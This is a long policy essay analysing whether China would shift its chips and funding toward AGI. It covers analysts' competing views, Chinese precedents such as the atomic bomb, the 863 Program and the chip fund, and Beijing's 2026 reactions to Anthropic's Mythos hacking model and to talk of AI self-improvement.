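| Situation | Lasting preference | Hedge | Necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips are scarce and leaders doubt that AGI is near | The state funds what applications need | The state also pays for capacity it may need later | The state pools its chips and buys all the foreign ones it can |
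| Chips become plentiful but beliefs stay the same | Most of the new chips serve users and industry | Much the same, with some larger training runs | Frontier-scale training starts at once |
| Chips stay scarce but leaders come to fear a lasting American lead | AI Plus keeps its chips | The state moves chips from applications to training | Little changes, because China was already doing all it could |

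So far outsiders have only been able to observe the first situation. The emergency programme for chips and the feasibility studies for ultra-large computing clusters look like preparation for a later attempt, but China would want domestic chips for its factories and phones anyway. This evidence counts against the view that China's current approach is purely a necessity, but does little to show whether it is a preference or a hedge. Only a change in what the leaders believe would show that clearly, and a large increase in China's chip supply would not.

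### Whether American talk of a race could cause a pivot

If China is waiting, American politicians and companies might provoke the pivot to AGI that they fear. When they insist that the winner of the AGI race will dominate the world, they give Beijing a reason to think that a lead would last and that coming second would be terrible. In the model, this raises both p and L.

Lovely made this complaint in Obsolete after a member of the congressional commission told Reuters that China was racing toward AGI. He found no evidence for this in the commission's 793-page report. He compared the claim to the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American politicians warned of a Soviet lead in missiles and the Soviets turned out to have four intercontinental ones. The race story has also been useful to companies. Transformer recounts that Sam Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a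 Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

There is some evidence that such talk affects debate in China. In the summer of 2025, the White House published its AI Action Plan, which opens by describing a race for global dominance. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America was at a meeting in Shanghai just afterwards, where a Chinese participant said this made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

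The usual reply is that Beijing would notice AGI without American speeches. Aschenbrenner expected the Party to take AGI seriously once it saw $10 trillion companies, trillion-dollar clusters and AI starting to automate software engineering. He now runs a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy, chips and data centres, so he benefits if people believe him. But the argument is sound, because Chinese officials can read benchmark results whether or not American politicians talk about a race.

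A more aggressive reply is that America should race even though doing so may provoke China. *Counter-considerations on AI arms races* calls this the "race thesis", the view that building AI that gives a decisive strategic advantage is America's best chance of seeing its values prevail, even if rivals react by starting their own projects. In extreme circumstances, they could react with a pre-emptive military strike on the United States. Anyone who holds the race thesis also has to answer Gwern's question about what America would do with its lead.

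The reply that Beijing will notice anyway addresses only half of the worry, because test results can show Chinese leaders that AGI is close but not how the United States would use it. To judge that, they have to rely on what Americans say and do, and threats of permanent dominance make second place look much worse than an offer to share the benefits would. Still, talk alone doesn't seem to be enough, since two years of loud American talk about a race have not produced a visible Chinese programme to centralise compute.

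## The view that China is already pursuing AGI

Some analysts think the Chinese state is already working seriously toward AGI, contrary to what both previous views assume. If they are right, China would not need to pivot.

### The Jamestown argument

Matthew Johnson made the fullest case for this view in the Jamestown Foundation article of October 2025. He calls AGI "a top-priority project" of the Party's planning apparatus and says frontier research and AI adoption support each other. Adoption brings growth and political legitimacy, while breakthroughs would give China an AGI under its own control. Under the new whole-nation system (新型举国体制, which Johnson translates as the "new national system"), the state builds computing centres, funds research and sets standards, and companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance turn the results into products.

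Johnson draws part of his evidence from Xi Jinping's remarks. At a Politburo study session in October 2018, Xi urged scientists to "bravely venture into the uncharted zones of AI's frontiers" and asked for disruptive breakthroughs in theory, methods and tools. In April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" in AI. Johnson reads these remarks as tacitly endorsing AGI, though neither passage mentions it. The 2025 session also had a more practical message, with the state broadcaster's headline calling on China to "maintain an application-oriented approach", according to the American Enterprise Institute (AEI).

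Johnson's evidence from local governments and research institutes is better, because these bodies have spent money. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute for general AI under Zhu Songchun. In 2023 the city announced measures to pool compute from several cloud providers, pay for research on large models and explore new paths to AGI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a centre for AGI software in 2024. The following April, Shanghai started a programme covering five subfields of AGI, including embodied and brain-inspired intelligence.

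The Chinese term for AGI is ambiguous, so it is unclear how much of this is about AGI in the American sense. In his newsletter High Capacity, Kyle Chan found that officials used "AI" and "AGI" almost interchangeably in such local plans. The plans promised the usual support for compute, data, models and applications, and did not describe a radical transformation of society.

Johnson also counts AI Plus as part of the pursuit of AGI, since it promotes AI agents and large models. This reads too much into AI Plus, because China could meet its targets without AGI. He predicted that Beijing would soon set more prescriptive targets for compute and model capability. Five months later, the planners wrote only a few words about AGI in the 15th Five-Year Plan, and governments usually say more about a top priority. Johnson has good evidence that parts of the Chinese state have paid for AGI research since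 2020, but not that AGI outranks their other aims.

### Research on other routes to AGI

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) made a similar claim in July 2022, before ChatGPT's release. CSET reported that China's strategy for leading the world in AI by 2030 included the pursuit of "general AI" that could act on its own in unfamiliar circumstances.

CSET's *Summary of "China's Cognitive AI Research"* describes a 2023 study that tested this view by examining hundreds of Chinese and English papers on brain-inspired AI, which tries to reproduce features of human thought such as reasoning, common sense, emotion and motivation. The researchers concluded that China was moving toward broadly capable AI "as a matter of state policy", and that many credible Chinese scholars took AGI seriously.

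Scientific papers are reasonable evidence of what researchers are trying to do, but much weaker evidence of what a government would give up for AGI, since a state can fund a few hundred brain-inspired projects without taking chips from other users. The study also looked at a part of the field that has mattered less than might have been expected. The Chinese systems that have since come closest to the American frontier, including DeepSeek's, are large language models.

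CSET's later work covers more routes to AGI. *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* warns that Western developers might struggle to switch to another approach if language models fall short. *Wuhan's AI Development*, published in May 2025, describes AGI as a goal that DeepSeek shares with other Chinese companies, research institutes and the national government. Responding to op-eds that praised China's practical approach, CSET researchers agreed that China was ahead in diffusion but said it had "by no means de-emphasized its state-sponsored pursuit of AGI". The routes they listed were language models, brain-inspired AI, systems that use brain-computer interfaces, and embodied AI.

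China's spending on robots has more than one possible explanation. CSET's *China's Embodied AI* (December 2025) examines how leading Chinese scientists and the government see robots as a way to overcome the limits of language models and reach AGI. But the Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out that robots would also help China with its ageing population and sluggish economy.

Backing four routes at once is sensible for a state that wants AGI and doesn't know how to get it. But it would leave China poorly placed if American laboratories showed that language models plus automated research were enough. Chinese leaders would then have to move people and money from brain-inspired AI and robotics into very large training runs. So even if CSET is right about China's aim, China might still need to pivot from several routes to one.

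### What company leaders want

The heads of several Chinese companies talk about AGI much as their American counterparts do. Yang Zhilin, the chief executive of Moonshot, has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", according to ChinaTalk. Wu Yongming, who runs Alibaba, argues that because wages make up half of the world's GDP, an AI with more than 80 per cent of human capabilities would create the world's largest industry. In September 2025 he called AGI a certainty and said artificial superintelligence was the ultimate goal.

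The most detailed statement comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek. He spoke to investors for almost four hours in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. DeepSeek did not confirm that the transcript was authentic (Feng, 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), and Bloomberg had not verified it when Fortune (2026) carried Bloomberg's story. But an institutional investor in DeepSeek vouched for it to China's National Business Daily (李 and 温, 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*).

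In the transcript, Liang says DeepSeek works only on the "main line" of AGI, meaning language models, step-by-step reasoning and agents. He treats products for consumers and businesses as by-products. DeepSeek doesn't make video generators because he thinks they have little to do with intelligence. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that he expects AI to learn to improve itself before it solves robotics. This is nearly the reverse of the embodied route that Qian found among prominent Chinese scientists, so the country's best-known AGI company and some of its best-connected AGI researchers have different plans for reaching AGI.

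These statements are weak evidence of the state's aims because the Party seems mostly to let founders talk about AGI without its approval. The transcript spread widely on mainland social media, and even Yicai, a state-owned outlet, reported that Liang puts AGI ahead of profit, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. Officials lose nothing by allowing such statements, and they would probably do so whether they wanted AGI themselves or only the useful models developed along the way.

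Funding is a better guide to whether China is already pursuing AGI. DeepSeek's first outside funding round, which closed in June 2026, raised about $7 billion. The investors included the national AI industry fund, Tencent and the battery maker CATL, according to the Hangzhou journalist 林 (2026), in *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*. State money has therefore gone to a company that openly puts AGI first. But DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, supplied about 40 per cent of the total, and a state fund might buy a stake in China's most famous AI company for prestige or profit. Liang also told investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails. ChinaTalk advises against taking this literally, since he was probably trying to reassure them that he would manage the money carefully.

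The allocation of chips is evidence against a state-led AGI project. According to the transcript, Huawei had assigned DeepSeek 16,000 of its Ascend 950 processors, fewer than it sold to the larger internet companies. Liang said those companies needed them more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips". If Beijing were directing scarce domestic chips toward AGI, DeepSeek would be an obvious recipient.

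A company can also aim for AGI without trying to get there first. Martin Chorzempa told Thompson that Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers and expect to piggyback on American work on alignment and security. Liang fits this description fairly well. He expects the United States to stay ahead for now, and wants to cut its lead to six months and then three, using a fraction of the compute. The companies' ambitions don't rule out the hedge, which may work in practice by having private laboratories stay close enough to the leaders to copy them.

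### The believer and the sceptic

In 2025 ChinaTalk published an imaginary debate between a believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a sceptic. They agree on most of the facts. Both accept that:

- the Politburo called for the development of AGI, or general-purpose AI, in spring 2023
- several local governments have AGI plans, and some founders sincerely want to build it
- the Bank of China promised one trillion yuan, about $140 billion, for AI over five years
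- nobody in China was building clusters of 100,000 chips, as American companies were

People who believe China is already pursuing AGI argue that when the Politburo met, a few months after ChatGPT appeared, everyone was talking about human-level AI, so its members must have had that in mind. Sceptics point to what the bureaucracy did next. A People's Daily article explained the term AGI by contrasting it with specialised AI. The industry ministry listed AGI alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots in a funding round, and the projects it described were data centres with 1,024 chips, about a hundredth the size of the American clusters.

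People who believe China is already pursuing AGI are impressed by the trillion yuan and the number of ministries at the launch. Sceptics point out that the money comes to $28 billion a year over five years, compared with the $100 billion a year planned for the American Stargate project, and that it also covers robotics, biomanufacturing and new materials.

Their dispute about chips matters most to whether China could pivot to AGI. The believer thinks American export controls are the only reason China has no giant clusters. The sceptic replies that China added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several such clusters, but scattered them across small sites that often stood idle. If the sceptic is right, China had no one who believed in AGI enough to gather the chips in one place, and a change of belief could matter more than more chips.

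ChinaTalk judged that the sceptic had won the debate, especially on government policy, but said it might change its mind if the government or major investors radically centralised resources and began to talk differently. Investors have since moved somewhat in this direction. At the time of the debate, no major Chinese start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion, with the possible exception of DeepSeek. By July 2026, DeepSeek was seeking money at a valuation of about $71 billion, having told investors that it was in no hurry to make a profit, though it paused the round after a leak. The sceptic's argument that investors were timid is therefore out of date. The argument about the government has held up much better, since Beijing has made no visible effort to pool the country's chips.

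### Four lenses on China's aims

Jacob Stokes's *Superpowers and AGI*, published in August 2026 by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, sides with neither the believer nor the sceptic. Stokes imagines a world in which AGI is imminent or already exists, and considers four ways of interpreting how far China is pursuing it. He concludes that China's approach is probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but it isn't the "North Star" for Chinese AI that it is for Silicon Valley, and Stokes thinks it might never be.

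A mixture is to be expected, given the evidence that companies, scientists and planners want different things. With a mixture, China might also move toward AGI without making a single decision to do so. Each year a few more officials might take AGI seriously and a little more money might go to it, without the sacrifices that would make this a pivot. The chip shortage would limit how far this could go.

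Stokes also doubts that AGI would automatically bring geopolitical dominance. A state would still have to apply it to particular tasks at a lower cost than the alternatives. Like Ding's theory, this view would give Chinese leaders a reason to keep investing in adoption.

### What each view predicts

The three views lead to different expectations about what Beijing does now and what it would do once its leaders believed AGI was close.

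| | Lasting preference | Fast follower's hedge | AGI already an aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AGI looks close | State support goes to whatever helps adoption | The state also builds up what takes longest to get, such as chips | The state funds AGI research directly and favours laboratories that pursue it |
| Once leaders think AGI is close | Adoption speeds up, and companies that want AGI pay for it themselves | Chips and researchers move abruptly into training | Existing AGI work grows, perhaps with no announcement |
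| What happens to AI Plus | It keeps its chips and money | It loses chips, at least until China catches up | It continues beside AGI research, with a smaller share of new chips |
| What would count against the view | The state takes chips from applications to train larger models | Leaders come to fear a lasting American lead but move nothing | AGI laboratories still get no special access to chips or money |

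Only the top and bottom rows contain much that can be checked today. The state funds AGI research directly, as Johnson and CSET say, which would be hard to explain if Chinese leaders had no interest in AGI. But the known sums are small, and the laboratory most committed to AGI has not had top priority for Huawei's chips.

The claim that China is already pursuing AGI has a weak and a strong version. The weak version, that Beijing wants AGI as one aim among many, is quite likely true. But China would still need to pivot, because it would have to take chips from some of its other aims to train a model on the American scale. Only the strong version, that AGI already comes first, would make a pivot unnecessary, and it is hard to reconcile with how China has allocated its chips.

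## How China changed course after earlier technological shocks

The Chinese state has changed its priorities before, often after a foreign advance alarmed its leaders. Those episodes give some idea of how long Beijing takes to decide and how long its decisions take to produce results, but they can't settle what it would do about AGI.

### The atomic bomb and the satellite

In 1946 Mao Zedong publicly dismissed the atomic bomb as a paper tiger, but his party was already privately interested in it. *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012) describes how the party's secret service began recruiting overseas Chinese scientists who knew about rockets and nuclear energy. The decisive shock came in September 1954, when Chinese artillery shelled Jinmen, an island held by the Nationalist government in Taiwan, and the United States threatened a nuclear attack. A month later Mao asked the Soviet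 leader, Nikita Khrushchev, for help with a nuclear programme. Khrushchev advised him to spend the money on the economy, but offered a small research reactor because he needed Mao's support in a power struggle in Moscow.

On 15 January 1955 the Party's Secretariat heard reports from the geology minister, his deputy and the physicist Qian Sanqiang. Prospectors had found uranium in two provinces. Mao said China would succeed with or without Soviet help, and the meeting approved a weapons programme, about four months after the shelling of Quemoy. *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II* (Burr, 2014) quotes what he later told the Politburo: "if we don't want to be bullied, we have to have this thing."

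*Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* puts the program's total cost at about 10.7 billion yuan in 1957 prices, and reports that the state's science budget grew more than sixfold in one year, to almost $100 million in 1956. Guidelines of July 1958 called for concentrating people, materials and money on nuclear weapons, and said that any other reconstruction project would "have to take second place". This is the clearest pivot in China's record, because the leaders stated that other projects would have to yield to it. They kept to this priority in 1961, when officials debated whether to stop the program after the Great Leap Forward had caused a famine. Mao insisted on continuing "even if the Chinese had to pawn their trousers", according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018).

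In 1957 the Soviet Union promised China a model bomb with blueprints, and equipment for enriching uranium. It cancelled the model bomb in June 1959 and had withdrawn its last nuclear advisers by August 1960. China tested its first bomb on 16 October 1964, nine years and nine months after deciding to build one. Historians disagree about how much the Soviet help mattered, but its withdrawal came too late to stop China. Shen and Xia think the help gave China a comprehensive nuclear industry, while *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* denies that the programme depended on it, noting that Moscow never delivered the reactor designs it had promised.

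American intelligence knew about the programme but misjudged it. Burr recounts that analysts expected a plutonium bomb and were startled to find that China had used highly enriched uranium, from a plant they had thought could not produce enough.

China took more than twelve years to match Sputnik, which the Soviet Union launched in October 1957. Mao called for a Chinese satellite in May 1958, and planners hoped to launch one before 1 October 1959, according to the National Bureau of Asian Research (2024). But Mao's order and the Soviet example did not make up for a lack of rocket engineers, and in January 1959 the planners put the project on hold to gain experience with small research rockets. They revived it in 1965 and reached orbit in April 1970.

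### The 863 Program

In March 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan to defend the United States against nuclear missiles, partly from space. Fisher, in *The PLA's High-Tech Future*, describes China's 863 Program, a state fund for advanced research, as a response to SDI. China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei* (2021) reports that in July 1985, more than two years after Reagan's announcement, space officials and scientists discussed how to answer it. On 3 March 1986 four prominent scientists wrote directly to China's paramount leader, Deng Xiaoping, who replied within two days that the matter could not wait. A team of 124 experts then drew up 15 projects, and Deng approved the plan on 6 October, with a projected budget of 10 billion yuan.

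Official histories, such as the Ministry of Science and Technology's *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, credit Deng's vision with turning the scientists' letter into a programme. Gewirtz shows in *The Futurists of Beijing* that this account leaves out Zhao Ziyang, the premier, whom the Party purged in 1989. Zhao had been working on the idea since October 1983, inspired by the American futurist Alvin Toffler, who thought that poor countries might skip stages of industrial development. Zhao set up research groups on what he called the New Technological Revolution, a phrase the four scientists also used in their letter. Deng replied that Zhao should take charge, but a widely used version of the reply omits Zhao's name. Deng could decide quickly because Zhao's officials had spent more than two years preparing.

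The 863 Program funded several fields rather than pursuing a single goal like the bomb. Nearly a third of the money went to biotechnology and about a quarter to information technology. Zhao told the scientists that no one could yet know which technologies would serve China best. One part of the programme aimed to develop intelligent computers, following a Japanese project to build machines that could reason. Its managers later turned to more conventional parallel computers and produced the first of these, Dawning 1, in 1993. The leadership did not approve a crewed space programme until September 1992.

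### The chip fund

China kept using the methods of its atomic bomb programme long after the danger that prompted them had receded. *China's Techno-Warriors* (Feigenbaum 2003) calls this a paradox, since the military approach to technology arose under the threats of 1950–69 and survived into what was perhaps China's safest period since the 1840s. In October 2019 the Party's Central Committee endorsed an updated version of this approach, called the new whole-nation system. It has to work through companies that have customers and shareholders, whereas under Mao the state owned the factories and laboratories it mobilised.

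Chinese officials were already worried about dependence on foreign chips, on which the country spent more than $200 billion a year, when Edward Snowden, a former contractor for American intelligence, revealed the scale of American electronic spying in June 2013. Vice Premier Ma Kai oversaw the response. The State Council published a chip development plan in June 2014, and a national chip fund opened that September. The fund eventually raised about 139 billion yuan ($22 billion).

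By late 2019 SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, was producing 14-nanometre processors, and another company backed by the fund was making advanced memory chips. That was progress, but Samsung in South Korea and TSMC in Taiwan had been making processors of a similar generation for about four years. Beijing raised a second, larger round for the fund in 2019. In 2022 corruption investigators detained several people who had managed the fund, but Beijing still raised a third, even larger round in 2024.

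### AI shocks from AlphaGo to DeepSeek

The Chinese Academy of Engineering, which advised the government, began a study of a new generation of AI in 2015. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google DeepMind, beat the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at Go, a board game that originated in China. It beat the Chinese champion Ke Jie in May 2017, in a match that Kai-Fu Lee compared to Sputnik. That July the State Council issued its plan for China to lead the world in AI by 2030. The academy's members already had the idea before AlphaGo's victories, which probably helped them win over the leadership.

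The 2017 plan set targets for the size of the AI industry but did not announce a central budget. The World Economic Forum's *Why China's AI breakthroughs should come as no surprise* describes the provincial plans and state-backed venture funds that followed. In June 2021 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed institute founded after the plan, announced Wu Dao 2.0, a language model with 1.75 trillion parameters. The model was an early sign that China could train very large models, but it did not lead to a product like ChatGPT.

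OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Five months later, on 28 April 2023, the Politburo issued a statement on AGI, with no central spending figure attached. Nobody outside the leadership knows who briefed the Politburo. The city of Beijing's AGI measures are dated 23 May, and the Jamestown Foundation calls them the first systematic local policy of their kind. At the end of August, regulators allowed Baidu and several other companies to open their chatbots to the public.

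The first result came only four months after the Politburo's decision because companies had already started on their own. Beijing's main contribution was to give permission. Baidu had shown its chatbot in March. The World Economic Forum says several Chinese firms, including DeepSeek's parent company, High-Flyer, stockpiled Nvidia chips before American controls took effect. The first broad controls came in October 2022, so these purchases also preceded ChatGPT.

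DeepSeek's R1 differed from the earlier shocks because it was a Chinese success. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, attended a meeting with the premier on 20 January 2025, the day R1 was released, and one with Xi Jinping in February. The Politburo held a study session on AI in April, and the AI Plus plan followed in August. But much of this was already under way. The premier had announced an AI Plus initiative in March 2024, and the national AI industry fund, with about 60 billion yuan, was registered three days before R1's release. R1 made the leaders more confident in a policy they already had. No technical result can yet be traced to their response.

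### The length of the delays

The table measures the time from the event usually remembered as the shock to the first substantial result, which was not always the one leaders wanted.

| Case | Shock | Decision | First result | Shock to decision | Decision to result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Taiwan Strait crisis, September 1954 | January 1955 | First test, October 1964 | 4 months | 9 years 9 months |
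| Satellite | Sputnik, October 1957 | May 1958 | Launch, April 1970 | 7 months | 12 years |
| 863 Program | SDI, March 1983 | October 1986 | Dawning 1 computer, 1993 | 3½ years | 7 years |
| Chip fund | Snowden leaks, June 2013 | September 2014 | 14-nanometre chips, late 2019 | 15 months | 5 years |
| 2017 AI plan | AlphaGo's first victory, March 2016 | July 2017 | Wu Dao 2.0, June 2021 | 16 months | 4 years |
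| ChatGPT | November 2022 | April 2023 | Chatbots open to the public, August 2023 | 5 months | 4 months |
| DeepSeek | R1, January 2025 | April 2025 | None yet traceable to the decision | 3 months | Unknown |

Beijing has responded faster to each successive AI shock, but its recent decisions also required smaller sacrifices. The Politburo could endorse AGI in a sentence without taking chips or money from anyone. Of the quick decisions, only the one to build the atomic bomb led to large sacrifices elsewhere, and it followed a threat of nuclear attack. A quick statement about AGI would therefore be weak evidence of how soon Beijing would make a decision that required sacrifices.

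Every result in the table took about four years or more, except the chatbots, which companies had already built. If China had to create the capacity to build AGI after its leaders became convinced, a year's warning would be far too short.

### Why some efforts succeeded and others stalled

Knowing that a goal could be reached helped China pursue it. Chinese physicists building a nuclear bomb knew that several countries had already built one, so they could treat each failure as a problem to solve rather than a reason to doubt that a bomb was possible. Chinese companies had a similar advantage after ChatGPT was released. By contrast, no country had a reliable missile defence system when China started Project 640 to develop one in 1964, and the project ended in 1982 without producing a reliable system. Feasibility alone wasn't enough, though, as the planners of China's satellite discovered in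 1959.

Control of the key inputs better explains why chips were harder for China than the bomb. China had its own uranium and, by the time the Soviet advisers left, much of the facilities and training it needed to finish the bomb. Its chipmakers need foreign machines for each new generation of chips. The most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, come only from the Dutch company ASML, and export controls keep them out of China. Beijing can pay a factory to use older machines for longer, but that is slower and more expensive than using the new ones.

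The number of customers mattered too. The bomb had one customer, the state, which needed only a few working weapons and could tolerate a high price. A chipmaker has to satisfy many companies that care about cost and reliability and might prefer a foreign supplier. It also has to keep improving its products, because a processor four years behind the best is already less useful, whereas a bomb based on the science of 1945 was still formidable in 1964. Private firms may do better than the state when there are many customers. Bequelin points to Stone, a private computer company founded in 1984, which quickly overtook state-led efforts to develop software for typing Chinese characters.

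The bomb programme was also unusually well protected from politics. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* reports that an "anti-rightist" campaign in the late 1950s sent 30 per cent of Peking University's physics graduates into rural exile, and argues that the programme survived such upheavals partly because senior leaders and the army shielded it. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran it, left daily technical decisions to the scientists. A single command would therefore not necessarily speed up an AGI project, because a commander who overruled the researchers, or sent them to political meetings, could slow it down.

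### Which case AGI resembles

Until someone builds AGI, the closest comparison is probably the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), because Chinese leaders would again see a rival spending enormous sums on something that might not work. China responded to SDI in 1986 by backing many fields at once, much as the state now funds language models, brain-inspired AI and robots. That approach allows for unexpected developments, but it is not a shift to pursuing AGI.

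A public demonstration of AGI would make the bomb a better comparison in some respects. Researchers would know that AGI was possible, and leaders might feel a threat serious enough to justify sacrifices. An AI system that could do research could also be valuable even if its only customer were the laboratory using it to build better models. But China would still need the chips, so its main difficulty would be the one the chip fund has faced for more than a decade. On balance, the chip fund is the best guide to how quickly a new AGI programme could produce results, although the bomb best illustrates what might persuade Beijing to pay for one.

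China's hydrogen bomb is a more hopeful precedent for a late start. China tested it in June 1967, only 32 months after its first atomic bomb. The same step took the United States more than seven years and the Soviet Union almost four, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. By 1964 China had the scientists, factories and test site to build on. Chinese AI today is in some ways closer to that position than to the one in 1955, since Chinese companies already train models within months of the frontier. The comparison fails if AGI requires many times more compute, because the hydrogen bomb did not require China to obtain a vast supply of parts that only foreigners could make.

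### Shocks that drew no response

These cases are a biased sample, since people remember the shocks that produced results. Accounts of Chinese mobilisation that include the bomb rarely mention Project 640 or Project 908, a chip programme of the 1990s that took so long to reach production that its technology was out of date. Leaving out such failures makes the Chinese state look better at turning decisions into technology than it is.

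The choice of shock creates another bias. The delay is four months if counted from the Taiwan Strait crisis, but several years if counted from the Korean War, when the United States had already threatened China with nuclear weapons. Official histories add to the problem because a story about a wise leader responding to a sudden danger is simpler than the years of reports and meetings that Gewirtz found behind the 863 Program.

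The most relevant omission may be GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI announced in May 2020. It persuaded many AI researchers that larger models would keep improving, and Chinese laboratories began building their own. But the Politburo made no comparable public statement until nearly three years later, five months after ChatGPT was released. Anyone could see what ChatGPT did, while the importance of GPT-3 was clear mainly to specialists. An American laboratory that automated its own research might at first produce an advance more like GPT-3, with little for China's leaders to see.

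## How Beijing reacted in 2026 as American models neared automated research

In 2026 American laboratories gave Chinese leaders a much stronger warning than GPT-3 had. One laboratory built a model that it considered too dangerous to release, and two months later it announced that AI was getting close to improving itself. The Chinese response is the closest thing so far to a test of whether China would turn to pursuing AGI, though officials can respond to an American announcement without believing that AGI is near.

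### Mythos and the claims about self-improvement

In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed Claude Mythos, a model that could find and exploit software weaknesses without human help. Anthropic offered it only to selected users, including the American and British governments and companies such as Apple and Google. According to ChinaTalk, fear of the damage Mythos could do led the White House to set up something close to compulsory pre-approval for frontier models.

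In early June, Anthropic announced that it was getting closer to recursive self-improvement. Chow reports that the company wanted "the option" of a temporary global pause in AI development, because people might lose control of systems that improved themselves. Critics dismissed such warnings as marketing. On 9 June, Anthropic opened Mythos to the public with some safeguards. Qian writes that OpenAI's Sam Altman was aiming for AI that could build its own successor by 2028.

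Beijing therefore had two developments to react to, AI hacking and AI self-improvement. Any security official could understand a model that broke into computers, but self-improvement was still largely a forecast by companies with a financial interest in it. Until November, Chinese officials talked about hacking and, in general terms, about losing control of AI, but hardly mentioned AI that does AI research.

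### Early warnings, April to June

Some of the first Chinese warnings came from scientists. From 17 to 19 April, Andrew Yao and Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University met the Canadian AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio and other foreign colleagues in London. Tsinghua AIR's *防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) summarises the statement they signed, which warned that groups with little technical skill might acquire some of a state's hacking abilities within a year and called on governments to prepare together.

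On 4 June, Li Yan of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, gave a fuller strategic assessment in *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives* (Li, 2026). Li describes Anthropic's list of approved users as an "exclusive AI club" that shuts most countries out of frontier AI. Li argues that China's national security would face grave threats if foreign powers cut the country off from advanced models, compute and technical standards. Li therefore treats independent Chinese capability as a matter of "safeguarding fundamental national interests" as well as of development.

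Li does not go on to argue for a pivot. The essay contains no mention of AGI or self-improvement, and no call for larger training runs or more money for laboratories. Li does cite China's ability to mobilise resources for major undertakings, the usual language of national technology drives, but as an advantage in governing AI. Li concludes that Mythos gives China a chance to build a better system of regulation and to argue for international cooperation.

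The NDRC, China's planning agency, also sounded cautious. At a press conference later in June, Zhou Haibing, one of its vice-ministers, paraphrased Xi Jinping's message on AI safety, saying China would control risks, strengthen prevention and explore cooperation with other countries on AI oversight. ChinaTalk's Irene Zhang takes the stress on prevention to mean that Beijing expects regulators to stop dangers before they spread. The promise to control risks is notable because the NDRC is also in charge of spreading AI, through AI Plus.

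The clearest demand for speed came from industry. *Mutually assured disruption?* (Shen, 2026) reports that Zhou Hongyi, founder of the Chinese security company 360, called Mythos a "cyber nuclear weapon" that China could not leave solely in American hands. Zhou sells cybersecurity, so he had a commercial reason to sound alarmed. That same month, Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Zhipu (Z.ai), told Elon Musk that China would have a model as good as Mythos before the end of the year.

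### Export limits and a "knockout game"

On 7 July Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models. According to ChinaTalk's summary of the report, the options included barring powerful future models from public release or restricting them to domestic use. This would have been a sharp change, since Chinese companies had built their international reputation on open-weight models. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) cites analysts who said new rules might be imminent now that Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was closing in on the frontier.

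In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati says it is unclear whether the discussion of such limits came from worry about misbehaving AI or from fear of leaking Chinese know-how. The second motive would be more relevant here, because a government that keeps its best models at home for that reason has started to treat them as strategic assets, like weapons or rare minerals, even if it hasn't decided to build AGI.

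Xi called for an overhaul of China's innovation system at about this time to beat foreign technological rivals. Huang Ping, an assistant dean at the Chinese University of Hong Kong's Shenzhen campus, made the same demand about AI in much more dramatic terms. In an 8 July article described in *Why AI race with US is a 'knockout game'* (Zhou, 2026), he warned that China could lose its technological sovereignty and national security to the United States, and that a decline in Chinese power could even shift the balance over Taiwan.

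Huang blamed the universities, arguing that China keeps its best researchers in state institutions, where rigid official targets stifle the disorderly creativity that breakthroughs need. He wanted "unconventional" reforms to train and fund AI talent, with leading companies taking over basic research. He also wanted strong support for open-source models to undercut expensive American ones. The planners had reserved unconventional measures for chips and other hardware, and Huang wanted them extended to AI researchers.

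The loser of a knockout game doesn't get another chance, so Huang rejects the fast follower's belief that it can catch up later. Anyone who agreed with him would pivot on fairly weak evidence that AGI was close. But he was writing on a social media account run by an institute where he is deputy director, and China's leadership did not adopt his language. His essay shows that a Chinese academic could publicly argue for a race in the summer of 2026, but not that anyone in power accepted the argument.

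### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi gave the leadership's own view on 17 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which he had never before attended in person. *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated* calls the speech his most detailed discussion of AI to date (Sheehan, 2026).

The official translation, *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), does not mention AGI, superintelligence or self-improvement. Xi compares AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet. He says it is moving "from the digital world into the physical world", praises AI Plus, and wants AI to upgrade traditional industries and create new ones. All his specific new promises are to foreign countries: 5,000 training places for people from developing countries, AI cooperation centres with six regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. He announces nothing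 about compute or the strength of Chinese models.

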